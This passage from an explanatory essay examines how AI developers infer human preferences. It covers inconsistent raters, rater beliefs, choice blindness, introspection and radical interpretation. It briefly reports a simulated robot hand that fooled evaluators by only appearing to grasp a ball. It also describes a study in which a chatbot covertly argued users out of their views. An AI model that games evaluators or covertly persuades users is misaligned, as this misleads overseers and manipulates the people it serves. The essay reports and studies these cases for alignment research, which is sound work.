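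The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Each theme contains both mild and severe requests, so someone who judges each request by its severity could easily have a ratio near 1, while someone who condemns every request about self-harm will have a lower one. The steadier raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency makes people systematically more lenient. It may instead show that people who judge by topic are stricter. The dataset also contains many borderline requests, for which a small change in who votes can easily reverse the majority.

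Carelessness is an obvious alternative explanation for the raters' contradictions, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and the type of content. The link with content doesn't rule out carelessness in the generic cases, though, because people can pay attention to a difficult question and stop reading when they reach another greeting.

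Another objection is that statisticians already know how to handle noisy ratings, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They think that if a rater picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. But they object that such models assume a preference behind every answer, and a better estimate of the noise won't reveal a preference the rater doesn't have.

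Random errors tend to cancel out as more ratings are collected, but an influence that affects most raters in the same way does not. In the 2026 study, Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in a model's first answer multiplied the odds that people would choose it by about 1.6. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so people may have good reason to prefer them. To correct for length, developers have to decide how much of this effect is a mistake, which requires a normative assumption.

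Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering out or discounting inconsistent raters produces better models. To learn more, they propose showing each rater about 5% of their items twice, which they estimate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They couldn't use age, education or politics to predict which raters would be inconsistent, so developers would have to test raters directly.

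### Steady raters who mean different things

A rater who scores consistently may still mislead developers. Suppose a man asks an AI system how to help his elderly parents, who keep falling, and it gives him a list of local organisations. Two raters are asked how helpful the answer is. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and scores it 90, while the other takes it to mean comforting and scores it 40. Each would give the same score again next month. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people.

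If the developers take this for a difference in values, they might train a separate model for each rater. But the two raters might agree completely if the developers asked one question about how informative the answer was and another about how comforting it was. Interviews could reveal this, as could statistical tests of whether different groups respond differently to particular items, but repeating the original question would not. Each rater meant something definite by their score, and developers can often find out what it was by asking.

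Slider scores are ambiguous in a similar way. Someone who gives every model low scores may be a strict marker or may dislike how all the models behave. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues noted that their data couldn't separate these explanations. Adjusting everyone's scores to the same average would correct for strict marking, but it would also remove evidence that a rater disliked all the models.

Raters can be consistent without having an opinion. A rater who leaves every slider at 50, or always picks the answer on the left, will pass a test that repeats the same items in the same positions. Swapping the positions would catch the rater who always picks the left, but not the one who leaves the sliders at 50. On the other hand, a person who gives the Kanye West answer two different scores may value both balance and frankness, and be unable to decide which matters more here. Ghafouri and colleagues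 call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating. That seems right if the aim is to find settled preferences, but people are undecided about some of the things they care about.

People's general principles may be more stable than their scores. In the 2026 study, participants reread a statement they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 46.8% edited it, usually only slightly. This was an easy test because participants saw their own words before answering, and people sometimes defend even choices they never made. Having participants write a new statement without seeing the old one would be more informative. Even a perfectly stable principle, such as a wish for factual answers, wouldn't determine which of two factual answers a person prefers.

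### What the rater believes the AI did

A rating can also mislead when the rater has a clear preference and reports it sincerely, because she can only judge what she thinks the AI system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, so people approved. Their approval was good evidence that they wanted the robot to grasp the ball, but the training process treated it as evidence that they liked what the robot had actually done.

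Lang and Forré propose to credit each rating to the behaviour that the rater believed she saw. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a computer program works and whether it has a security flaw. Let R(ω) be how much the rater values feature ω, λ(ω) how strongly the feature is really present, and ε(ω) how strongly she believes it is present. The true value of the behaviour to her, G, and the rating she gives, F, are then

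G = Σ λ(ω) R(ω)

F = Σ ε(ω) R(ω)

where both sums run over all the features. The two are equal if she sees the behaviour correctly. The aim is to work out R from her ratings and then use it to calculate G.

Suppose she values a working program at 3 and a security flaw at −5, and rates three programs that all work.

| Program | Does it have a flaw? | Does she notice one? | Her rating | True value to her |
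|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 3 | 3 |
| B | Yes | No | 3 | −2 |
| C | Yes | Yes | −2 | −2 |

A system given only her ratings of A and B will infer that she doesn't mind flaws if it assumes she noticed everything. If it is told that she missed the flaw in B, it can't infer from either rating how she values flaws. The value could be −5, 0 or even 5. She noticed the flaw in C and took off 5 points, so the system can infer from that rating that the value is −5. It can then calculate that B is worth −2 to her, although she gave it 3.

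Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The remaining ambiguity consists of every change to R that would leave all her ratings the same but alter the true value of a possible behaviour of the AI system. It disappears if the real features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the examples she rated. She must recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time, but she doesn't have to understand every example.

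The proof assumes that the system already has an accurate account of what she believes about each example. Without one, her three ratings could also mean that she noticed the flaw in B and thought it was harmless. Both explanations predict the same scores, but they have different implications for whether the AI system should write more programs like B. Lang and Forré also point out that a trivial model of her beliefs always fits. It has a single feature, "goodness", and specifies how much goodness each behaviour has and how much she believes it has. Much like Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate planners, this model can combine any set of ratings with any set of true values, and specifying it correctly would require already knowing her values.

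With program B, developers could show her the flaw and ask whether she had noticed it. That becomes harder when an AI system's work is too complicated for her to follow, which is the situation that most concerns Lang and Forré. They show that the system can use a broader model of her beliefs in place of an exact one, if the broader model can represent every combination of values and ratings that the exact one can, and if her ratings leave no ambiguity within it. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, perhaps by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this as speculative and haven't tested it. Developers would also need a way to check that the simulated evaluator misses the same flaws as the real one.

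The main theory also assumes that a rater gives each example one definite score. The person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 did not, and a model of their beliefs could explain the three scores only if they believed something different about the greeting each time.

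## People who defend choices they did not make

One way to clarify an ambiguous rating is to ask the rater why she gave it. Similarly, a company can show users what its system has inferred about them and ask whether it is right. Both methods depend on people knowing what they chose and why. Psychologists have tested whether they do by misleading people about their own choices.

### The card trick

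In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table, and asked the person to pick it up and explain why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the person had just turned down.

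Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them immediately. The researchers interviewed everyone afterwards and let those who suspected something pick out the swapped faces. Someone who has caught one swap will look out for more, so the researchers also calculated detection rates without the trials after each person's first detection. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) gives the corrected figures.

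| | All swaps | Without trials after a first detection |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed at once | 13% | 8.2% |
| Noticed at once or identified later | 26% | 20.4% |

Even people who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of swaps immediately. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

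People explained the choices they hadn't made as fluently as the ones they had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations were plainly invented, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said she liked the woman's dark hair. Others described the original face, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman mentioned her smile. Many, like "she has a nice face", could apply to either. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people usually make up their reasons even when nobody has swapped anything. The similarity between the explanations is compatible with that, but it could also mean that people described whichever face they were holding.

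### Moral views, votes and AI answers

Choosing between strangers' faces matters little to most people, so researchers went on to test opinions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises this work. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a survey form that changed after they filled it in, so that their answers seemed to support the opposite moral position. People noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time, and some defended the reversed position. In a 2013 experiment, reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

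Some effects seem to last. In-Mind's *It's your choice!* describes a study in which people who accepted exaggerated versions of their own symptom ratings were more likely to report worse symptoms a week later. In another study, people who accepted altered answers about how often they broke social norms tended to give higher figures four weeks later. People who accept a false answer may have been less sure of the true one, which could explain part of the difference. But if the effect is real, asking someone to confirm a mistaken inference can make the inference more accurate afterwards.

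Wu also tried the trick on people rating AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers, and after four of the comparisons the next screen showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One person had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the screen instead showed the rejected answer, a muddled one that described Lucifer as a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

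The explanations show that people retained more of their original choices than the 9% detection rate suggests. In 42 explanations they cited something found only in the swapped-in answer, but in 69 they cited something from the answer they had originally chosen. Another 71 were too vague to trace. Language models did most of this sorting and counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly objected. If a clear reference to the original answer also counted, as it does in some other experiments, the detection rate could be as high as 44% (87 of 200).

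Wu concludes that the preferences used in RLHF are unstable. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because each person had already made a choice before the swap, and an ordinary rating system would have recorded that choice correctly. The experiment is better evidence against the safeguard of showing raters their recorded preferences and assuming that anyone who doesn't object agrees.

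### Noticing without saying so

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer and afterwards asked participants to identify the swapped pairs. With colour photographs, participants had said nothing about 138 swaps but later identified 115 of them. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened more when they saw a swapped picture than the one they had chosen, whether or not they said anything.

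Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. That figure combines the experiment using photographs with a second one using faces, where people later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps (29%). The experiment using faces is closer to the original, and some of those 20 may have been lucky guesses. People's pupils may also widen in surprise without their knowing what surprised them. Choice blindness therefore probably occurs, but less often than the early detection rates suggest.

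Users who notice an error without mentioning it also make confirmation less reliable. Ten people in the photograph experiment noticed a swap but didn't report it at the time. Eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were shown, even though they knew they hadn't chosen it. A user might likewise agree with an assistant's account of him that he knows is wrong, because he assumes the assistant has a reason for it or because he wants to end the conversation.

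### Wrong about why

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their responses. In their best-known experiment, people chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When explaining their choices, people described differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

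The stockings experiment shows an influence on the group but not which individuals it affected. Someone who chose the pair on the right might have chosen it wherever it was placed. Swapping what someone chose lets researchers catch that person giving a reason that can't be true, which is why Johansson and colleagues saw their method as an advance. However, the people in the stockings experiment were explaining a choice they had actually made, as users normally are.

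*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal in the stockings experiment. A woman may know that the pair on the right seemed finer to her and be wrong only about what caused that impression. People often need experiments to discover causes, including the causes of their own behaviour.

The man who watches videos every night might say "I'm thirsty", "I want to read more" and "I watch because I'm tired". The experiments give little reason to doubt the first statement. People are seldom wrong about a current sensation or a simple want. They also seem to notice swaps more often when they know the options well. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps. The third statement is much less reliable because it identifies a cause. Switching off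 automatic playback for a month would test it better than asking him again.

"I want to read more" is harder to classify. It describes a lasting attitude, and the man may have arrived at it partly by interpreting himself. According to Peters (2017), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people in these experiments don't realise when they are interpreting themselves or inventing an attitude. If so, the man's feeling that he simply knows he wants to read more is weak evidence that he does. He may still be right, because interpretations can be accurate.

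### A better interview

Petitmengin and colleagues thought that people failed to notice swaps partly because the original experimenters questioned them badly. They repeated the experiment with faces. Each person made 15 choices, three of which were swapped, and had as much time as they wanted. For two of the swaps, the researchers handed over the wrong photograph and asked why the person had chosen it, as in the original experiment. For the third, they handed over the wrong photograph face down and interviewed the person before turning it over.

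This interview avoids asking for reasons. The interviewer brings the person back to the moment of choosing and asks what they were seeing, hearing and feeling. If the person starts to generalise or justify, the interviewer returns them to that moment. The interviewer asks how they went about choosing only when they seem absorbed in the memory.

After a guided interview, people detected the swap 80% of the time. Without the interview, their results resembled those of Johansson and colleagues. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts. The high detection rate shows that people can recall which face they chose. It is weaker evidence that they can recall why they chose it, because someone who has just spent several minutes recalling a face should recognise that another face is wrong, even if she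 is mistaken about why she preferred the first.

These rates can be used to estimate how much evidence a confirmation provides. Suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to have preferred answer A or answer B. It tells her that she preferred A, and she accepts this. If people accept a true statement 99% of the time and a false one 91% of the time, as Wu's raters did, her acceptance raises the probability that she preferred A from 50% to only 52%. If they accept a false statement only 20% of the time, as after a guided interview, the probability rises to 83%.

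An objection is stronger evidence than agreement. Even at the rates for Wu's raters, if she denies having preferred A, there is a 90% chance that she preferred B. A system's designers should therefore take objections seriously and treat silence or a quick "yes" as weak support. The percentages depend on the assumed 99% and apply to a choice made moments earlier. How often people would accept a false account of their lasting values is unknown.

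### What "the user confirmed it" means

Suppose the assistant tells the man, "You would rather spend your evenings reading, but you lapse when you're tired", and he agrees. Philosophers use the term first-person authority for the special weight we normally give to what people say about their own minds. What his agreement confirms depends on where that authority comes from.

On one traditional account, he knows what he wants by looking inward and finding the wish to read, much as he might look into a room and see a chair. His agreement then reports something that only he can observe directly. He could still look carelessly or describe the wish badly, so it would help to repeat the question at different times and in different words. His report can also be right or wrong, since the wish existed before the assistant asked about it.

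On another account, he infers what he wants, partly from his own behaviour. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011) sets out a version of this view, on which we interpret ourselves much as we interpret other people, but with some extra clues, such as inner speech and mental images. The man remembers buying novels, feeling guilty at midnight and telling himself to stop, and concludes that he would rather read. His agreement with the assistant is then a second opinion based on much of the same evidence. It adds most when it draws on thoughts he has never expressed. If he treats the assistant's statement as a clue, he may be repeating its conclusion, just as someone holding the wrong photograph may infer that she must have liked that face.

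The philosopher Richard Moran offers a third account, in which people often answer questions about their attitudes by making up their minds. When someone asks the man whether he would rather read, he thinks about novels, videos and what he has to do tomorrow, and decides, rather than searching for an existing preference. His answer has authority because the decision is his to make. This account is less plausible for thirst, which he can't decide to have, than for a view about how to spend his evenings.

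On Moran's account, the user's agreement commits him to reading, and the assistant has good reason to help him. But his agreement doesn't show that the assistant was right about what he preferred last month, because he may have had no settled preference until it asked. Similarly, someone who defends the swapped face in her hand may be judging it afresh and finding things to like. If so, her judgement may be sincere, and her only mistake is thinking that it explains her earlier choice.

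The experiments don't establish which account is correct, and different accounts may fit different states of mind. A designer can still ask for the kind of answer the system needs. The man reports a past preference when he answers "Is this what you wanted last month?" and makes a decision when he answers "Is this what you want me to do from now on?" The decision is enough for a system that only reminds him to read. A system that will extend his values to situations he has never considered also depends on the report, because it will generalise from its explanation of what he did.

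### Whether people are right by definition

Some researchers avoid the question of accuracy by treating people as the final authority on human values. Sophie Bridgers and her co-authors did this in an essay on combining human and AI judgement, writing that human values are an area where people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI system. A critic replied that people answer differently in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them later. People might even prefer an AI system's judgement to their own, and if they were always right about their values, they would also be right that the system knew better.

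Bridgers and her co-authors then clarified their claim. They accepted that people make mistakes about their values, for example under time pressure or when they lack expertise, but argued that nothing can be a human value unless people hold it. In their view, an AI system's action isn't aligned with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They conceded that "accuracy" had been a misleading word, and said instead that people are by definition the source of information about human values. The critic agreed with that.

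Bridgers and her co-authors still disagreed with the critic about what to do. They wanted to improve people's answers through deliberation, expert judgement and help from AI. In their plan, selected people would answer questions about their values, an AI system would turn the answers into a written constitution, and the same people would review it. The critic thought this plan was doomed, because people's conclusions can depend on what they happened to read first and because snap judgements may be an important part of being human. A sufficiently capable system could also predict what the reviewers would decide, so they would not need to meet. Bridgers and her co-authors asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without consulting people.

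That is a good reply, but consulting the reviewers would test only whether the system had predicted their verdict, not whether the verdict was right. Someone would still have to make a normative assumption about which conditions count as best.

### When the asker can change the answer

A system that asks people to confirm their values also chooses the wording, and may give them reasons to agree. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that AI-written reasons for or against an answer change how plausible people find it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared a single persuasive conversation with hints spread over two months.

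Researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, some users of the ordinary version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

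To compare covert and open persuasion, Velez and colleagues counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a scale combining three questions, the covert effect was about a tenth as large as the open one and barely statistically significant.

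The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it raised basic income, the sentences naming it came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. People whose earlier conversations suggested there would be more openings encountered more of these arguments but were no more persuaded.

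This is fairly reassuring about an assistant that drops occasional hints. It is much less reassuring about one that asks for confirmation, because it raises the subject itself, has the person's attention and records the answer immediately. Opinions moved by 21 points under these conditions. People in the open conversation were also far more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so recognising persuasion evidently doesn't prevent it from working.

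The 21 points may overstate the lasting change, since Velez and colleagues measured it right after the conversation. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. They also chose basic income for the first test because few people have firm views on it, and a man may be harder to persuade about his own evenings. But his agreement doesn't need to last if the assistant's objective is only to get a recorded "yes".

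A company could measure how much its question influences the answer by randomly telling some users that they would rather spend their evenings reading and others that they would rather watch videos. If 90% of the first group and 85% of the second agreed, at least 75% of users would accept whichever statement they received. Their agreement, even if sincere, would be almost useless for checking what they prefer.

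Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can look for it. An auditor who read the man's conversations could find the argument that changed his mind about reading. The auditor would find it harder to decide whether that argument was manipulative or had helped him work out what he wanted, especially if Moran is right that people often settle what they want by considering reasons.

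## Interpreting a stranger from scratch

An assistant that asks a man to confirm what he wants already understands his language and assumes he knows roughly what books and videos are. Philosophers have asked how much an interpreter could learn without this help. In radical interpretation, the interpreter must work out what a stranger believes, wants and means, all at once, from the stranger's behaviour and circumstances alone. The exercise shows how much any inference about what someone wants depends on assumptions about the rest of their mind.

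### A rabbit runs past

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "rabbit". To test this, he asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the man agrees. He also has to guess which of the man's words means "yes". He can do this by repeating things the man has just said and noting which word the man usually replies with.

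The linguist has to ask questions as well as listen, even though his questions may influence the man's answers. Suppose the man has one word for animals and another for rabbits. He says only one of them at a time, so the linguist will never learn that both apply to a rabbit unless he asks.

Over many tests, the man agrees to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". The word could still refer to rabbits, brief stages of rabbits' lives, or attached rabbit parts. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but he would first have to translate "same", and he can adjust that translation to make the man's answer fit any of the three translations of "gavagai".

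In his later book *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine says he meant this example to illustrate only the reference of single words. His more controversial thesis is that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers do and still give conflicting translations of whole sentences. He has no real case of this, since nobody is going to translate the same unknown language from scratch twice, so he relies on an artificial example involving unusual geometries. Quine's translator works by empathy, imagining himself in the speaker's situation, and is "bound to impose about as much as he discovers".

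Donald Davidson turned from translation to belief. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974), a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. You can reach that conclusion only because you already know a good deal about what he believes.

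An interpreter who meets a complete stranger knows neither what the stranger believes nor what the stranger's words mean, and needs each to work out the other. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concludes that the interpreter has to work out both together, and he takes decision theory as a model of how to do it. His interpreter starts by assuming that the stranger is right about most things, and allows for mistakes where they are easy to explain. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thinks interpreters have no choice about it, because until they have matched the stranger's sentences with some of their own, there are no mistakes to find.

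### Why Karl takes his umbrella

*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) gives the interpreter far more information. The interpreter knows everything about a stranger, Karl, as a physical system, including the history of every particle in his body and what would have happened if things had been different. This is more than the complete table of behaviour in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it includes the workings of Karl's brain. Lewis asks how these physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, rather than how someone could find out what he wants.

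Suppose Karl picks up an umbrella as he leaves home. Let D be how much more he values being dry than being wet, and let c be the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Let q₁ be the probability, in his opinion, that he will stay dry if he takes it, and q₀ the probability if he leaves it behind. He takes it if

(q₁ − q₀) × D > c

Karl may value being dry at 10 and think the umbrella raises his chance of it by 20 percentage points, or he may value it at 4 and think the umbrella raises the chance by 50 points. In both cases the left side is 2, so he takes the umbrella if c is 1. If Karl wants to get wet, D is negative, but he will still take the umbrella if he believes strongly enough that carrying one brings on rain. If he doesn't care about the weather, he may take it because he thinks umbrellas keep dogs away. Any desire can explain the act if the interpreter is free to choose a belief to go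 with it.

Watching Karl for longer helps less than one might expect, because each new act is evidence about a belief only if we assume another desire. If he also brings in his washing, for example, he probably expects rain, provided he wants the washing dry.

### Solving for both with gambles

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way to separate the two in the 1920s. As Bradley describes it in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, the interpreter first finds something that Karl doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely to be true as false. A coin landing heads will do if Karl would like to win an opera ticket but doesn't mind whether he wins it on heads or on tails.

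The interpreter then uses the coin to measure how much Karl wants things. Suppose Karl is indifferent between two gambles, one that pays W on heads and Z on tails, and one that pays X on heads and Y on tails. Writing U for the value of each prize to him, MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, show that the equal probabilities cancel, which leaves

U(W) − U(X) = U(Y) − U(Z)

The difference in value between W and X is therefore the same as the difference between Y and Z. The interpreter can build a scale by repeating this procedure. For example, the interpreter might assign 10 to the opera ticket and 0 to winning nothing. If Karl is indifferent between a certain book and a coin toss for the ticket, the book is worth 5. If he is indifferent between a coffee and a coin toss for the book, the coffee is worth 2.5.

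The interpreter works out Karl's beliefs last. Suppose he is indifferent between the coffee and a gamble that gives him the opera ticket if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. The gamble must be worth 2.5 to him, like the coffee, so he thinks the chance of rain is 2.5 ÷ 10, or 25%. If Karl rates the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella at 1 on this scale, and he trusts it to keep him dry, the interpreter can now infer from his taking it that he values staying dry at more than 4.

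The method works only if Karl is rational in a strict sense, judging each gamble by multiplying the value of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. If he thinks the chance of rain is 15% but gives unlikely prizes too much weight, so that he bets as if it were 25%, the method will give 25% as his belief. He also has to value the opera ticket equally in wet and dry weather, and to trust the person offering the gamble. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey himself stopped treating these probabilities as measurements of a psychological state and instead treated them as a condition of consistency within the theory that people maximise expected utility.

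Karl must also understand the offer, which is a serious problem if nobody can yet speak to him. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that this is why Davidson rejected Ramsey's method. Davidson and Lewis preferred a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which needs only Karl's preferences about what is true, such as whether he would rather it were sunny or cloudy tomorrow. Those preferences don't fully separate belief from desire. The table gives two interpretations of Karl's attitudes to tomorrow's weather.

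| Weather | Steady Karl: probability | Steady Karl: value | Hopeful Karl: probability | Hopeful Karl: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 30% | 1 | 45% | 0.67 |
| Cloud | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Rain | 30% | −1 | 15% | −2 |

Multiplying probability by value gives 0.3 for sun, 0 for cloud and −0.3 for rain in both interpretations. Both interpretations also rank all the possibilities in the same order, including combinations such as "sun or cloud". But steady Karl thinks cloud is more likely than sun, and hopeful Karl thinks the reverse. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that Jeffrey's theory generally doesn't settle which of two possibilities a person thinks is more likely, unless there is no limit to how much a person can want something.

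The two interpretations predict Karl equally well, but they can lead to different choices when a machine acts for him using its own, better forecast. Suppose the machine has to choose a day for his picnic. Saturday has a 60% chance of sun and a 40% chance of rain, and Sunday will certainly be cloudy. Saturday is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by steady Karl's values and Sunday is worth 0, so the machine should choose Saturday. Saturday is worth only 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 by hopeful Karl's values, so it should choose Sunday. The choices differ because each set of values fits Karl's preferences only when combined with its matching beliefs, and the machine has replaced his beliefs with its own.

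Decision theorists have several ways of getting a unique answer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of them would help a radical interpreter. Leonard Savage's theory requires people to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that leads to the same result whether or not a meteorite has killed everyone. James Joyce adds facts about which of two things a person thinks more likely, but those are among the facts the interpreter was supposed to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, but no choice of dinner would reveal that someone prefers "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" to "if it's beef, there will be beer".

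These objections are much less damaging for an engineer than for a philosopher who wants to derive minds from physics, because an assistant can ask Karl how likely he thinks rain is. But his answer is a report, and the engineer needs some reason to trust it.

### Making sense of people

Lewis proposes six principles that an interpretation of Karl should satisfy as well as possible.

| Principle | What the interpretation should do |
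|---|---|
| Charity | Give Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, allowing for the life he has led |
| Rationalization | Give him beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for how he moves |
| Truthfulness | Have him try to speak truly and expect the same of the people he talks to |
| Generativity | Assign meanings to his sentences by a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
| Manifestation | Let his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
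| Triangle | Give him the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis would start by using charity and rationalization to explain everything Karl does, treating his speech as just one more kind of behaviour. The interpreter works out what Karl's sentences mean afterwards, so a statement like "I want to read more" has no special authority at the start. Lewis also admits that his manifestation principle covers only beliefs. He thinks there should be a similar principle for desires but doesn't see how to state it, so he has no rule for how far people's desires should show in what they say.

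Charity comes in several versions. On Davidson's, we interpret people as mostly right by our own standards. Lewis considers that too crude, because someone with Karl's upbringing and evidence might understandably go wrong. He would interpret Karl as reasonable, believing roughly what we would have believed if we had seen what he has seen. For desires, Lewis assumes that Karl is like us, in that some set of basic values would produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. The match need only be rough because Karl may have learned to like different things, such as raw eel.

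The principle of charity works well for the umbrella. Nothing in an ordinary life suggests that umbrellas bring on rain, so Karl probably doesn't believe it, and he probably wants to stay dry. The principle helps much less with the man who watches videos every night, because wanting to watch videos is ordinary, and so is wanting to read but lapsing when tired. An engineer who loves novels may find it more charitable to assume he wants to read, while one who relaxes with videos may assume he wants to watch them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise the same difficulty, that three charitable interpreters with different desires would interpret the same person in three ways.

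Lewis anticipates the complaint that charity relies on the interpreter's opinions, and asks whether it would be better to rely on opinions the interpreter doesn't hold. That is a fair reply, since any interpreter has to start from some opinions. But if designers use their own values to infer the man's, they can't then confirm the inference by checking that the result seems sensible to them. People whose values really are unusual are the most likely to suffer from this.

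The principle of charity serves much the same purpose as a normative assumption but has a different status. An engineer who assumes that people choose well apart from random slips is making a guess that may be wrong about the man being interpreted. Lewis thinks his principles are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, so a set of attitudes that didn't even roughly satisfy them wouldn't count as beliefs and desires. On his view, it is a separate, well-confirmed fact that nearly everyone has attitudes that do roughly satisfy them. *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides, 2025) also takes from Davidson the lesson that charity isn't optional.

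If Lewis is right, engineers don't have to justify ignoring the interpretation on which a woman hates everything she eats. An agent that always chose what was worst by its own lights wouldn't have desires in the ordinary sense. But the principles settle much less about ordinary lapses. Lewis wants them to be platitudes of common sense and keeps specialist science out of them. We know from common sense that tired people give in to temptation, but not how much they undervalue the future, and a machine needs a number for that to decide when to overrule a choice.

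In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), Lewis uses the example of a faulty pocket calculator to make a point that could help with lapses. In every normal calculator of that model, a certain physical state stores a particular number. The faulty one can be in the same state without the usual effects. Lewis thinks the state still stores the number, because that is what it does in calculators of that kind. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that is the desire for fame in people generally, even if that state never affects what he does.

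This gives a clear sense to the claim that the man wants to read although he never opens a book. He could be in a state that leads most people to read, while something else in him blocks its effects. Testing the claim would require finding such a state and tracing its effects in many people. It would also require deciding who counts as his kind, since a state might work one way in people generally and another in people who sleep badly. Lewis accepts that what the person wants is indeterminate if different choices of kind give different answers and nothing favours one of them.

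### When two interpretations both fit

Suppose two interpretations of the man's evenings satisfy every constraint. Quine thinks there is then nothing more to find out. He writes that sentences have no meaning beyond what the translator's fumbling procedures can produce, so no meaning is hidden from the translator. In his view, some translation manuals are better than others, and the only plain facts are how smoothly conversation and negotiation go when people use them.

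Applied to values, this would mean that a system has passed every possible test once it predicts the man well and interacts smoothly with him. A second system that attributed different values to him and did equally well would be just as correct. But they might not do equally well for long. Quine accepts the philosopher Robert Kirk's remark that using one translation manual instead of another could change how people speak afterwards. Similarly, two assistants that acted on different interpretations would give the man different evenings. His reactions would be new evidence, although by then the assistants might have changed what he wants.

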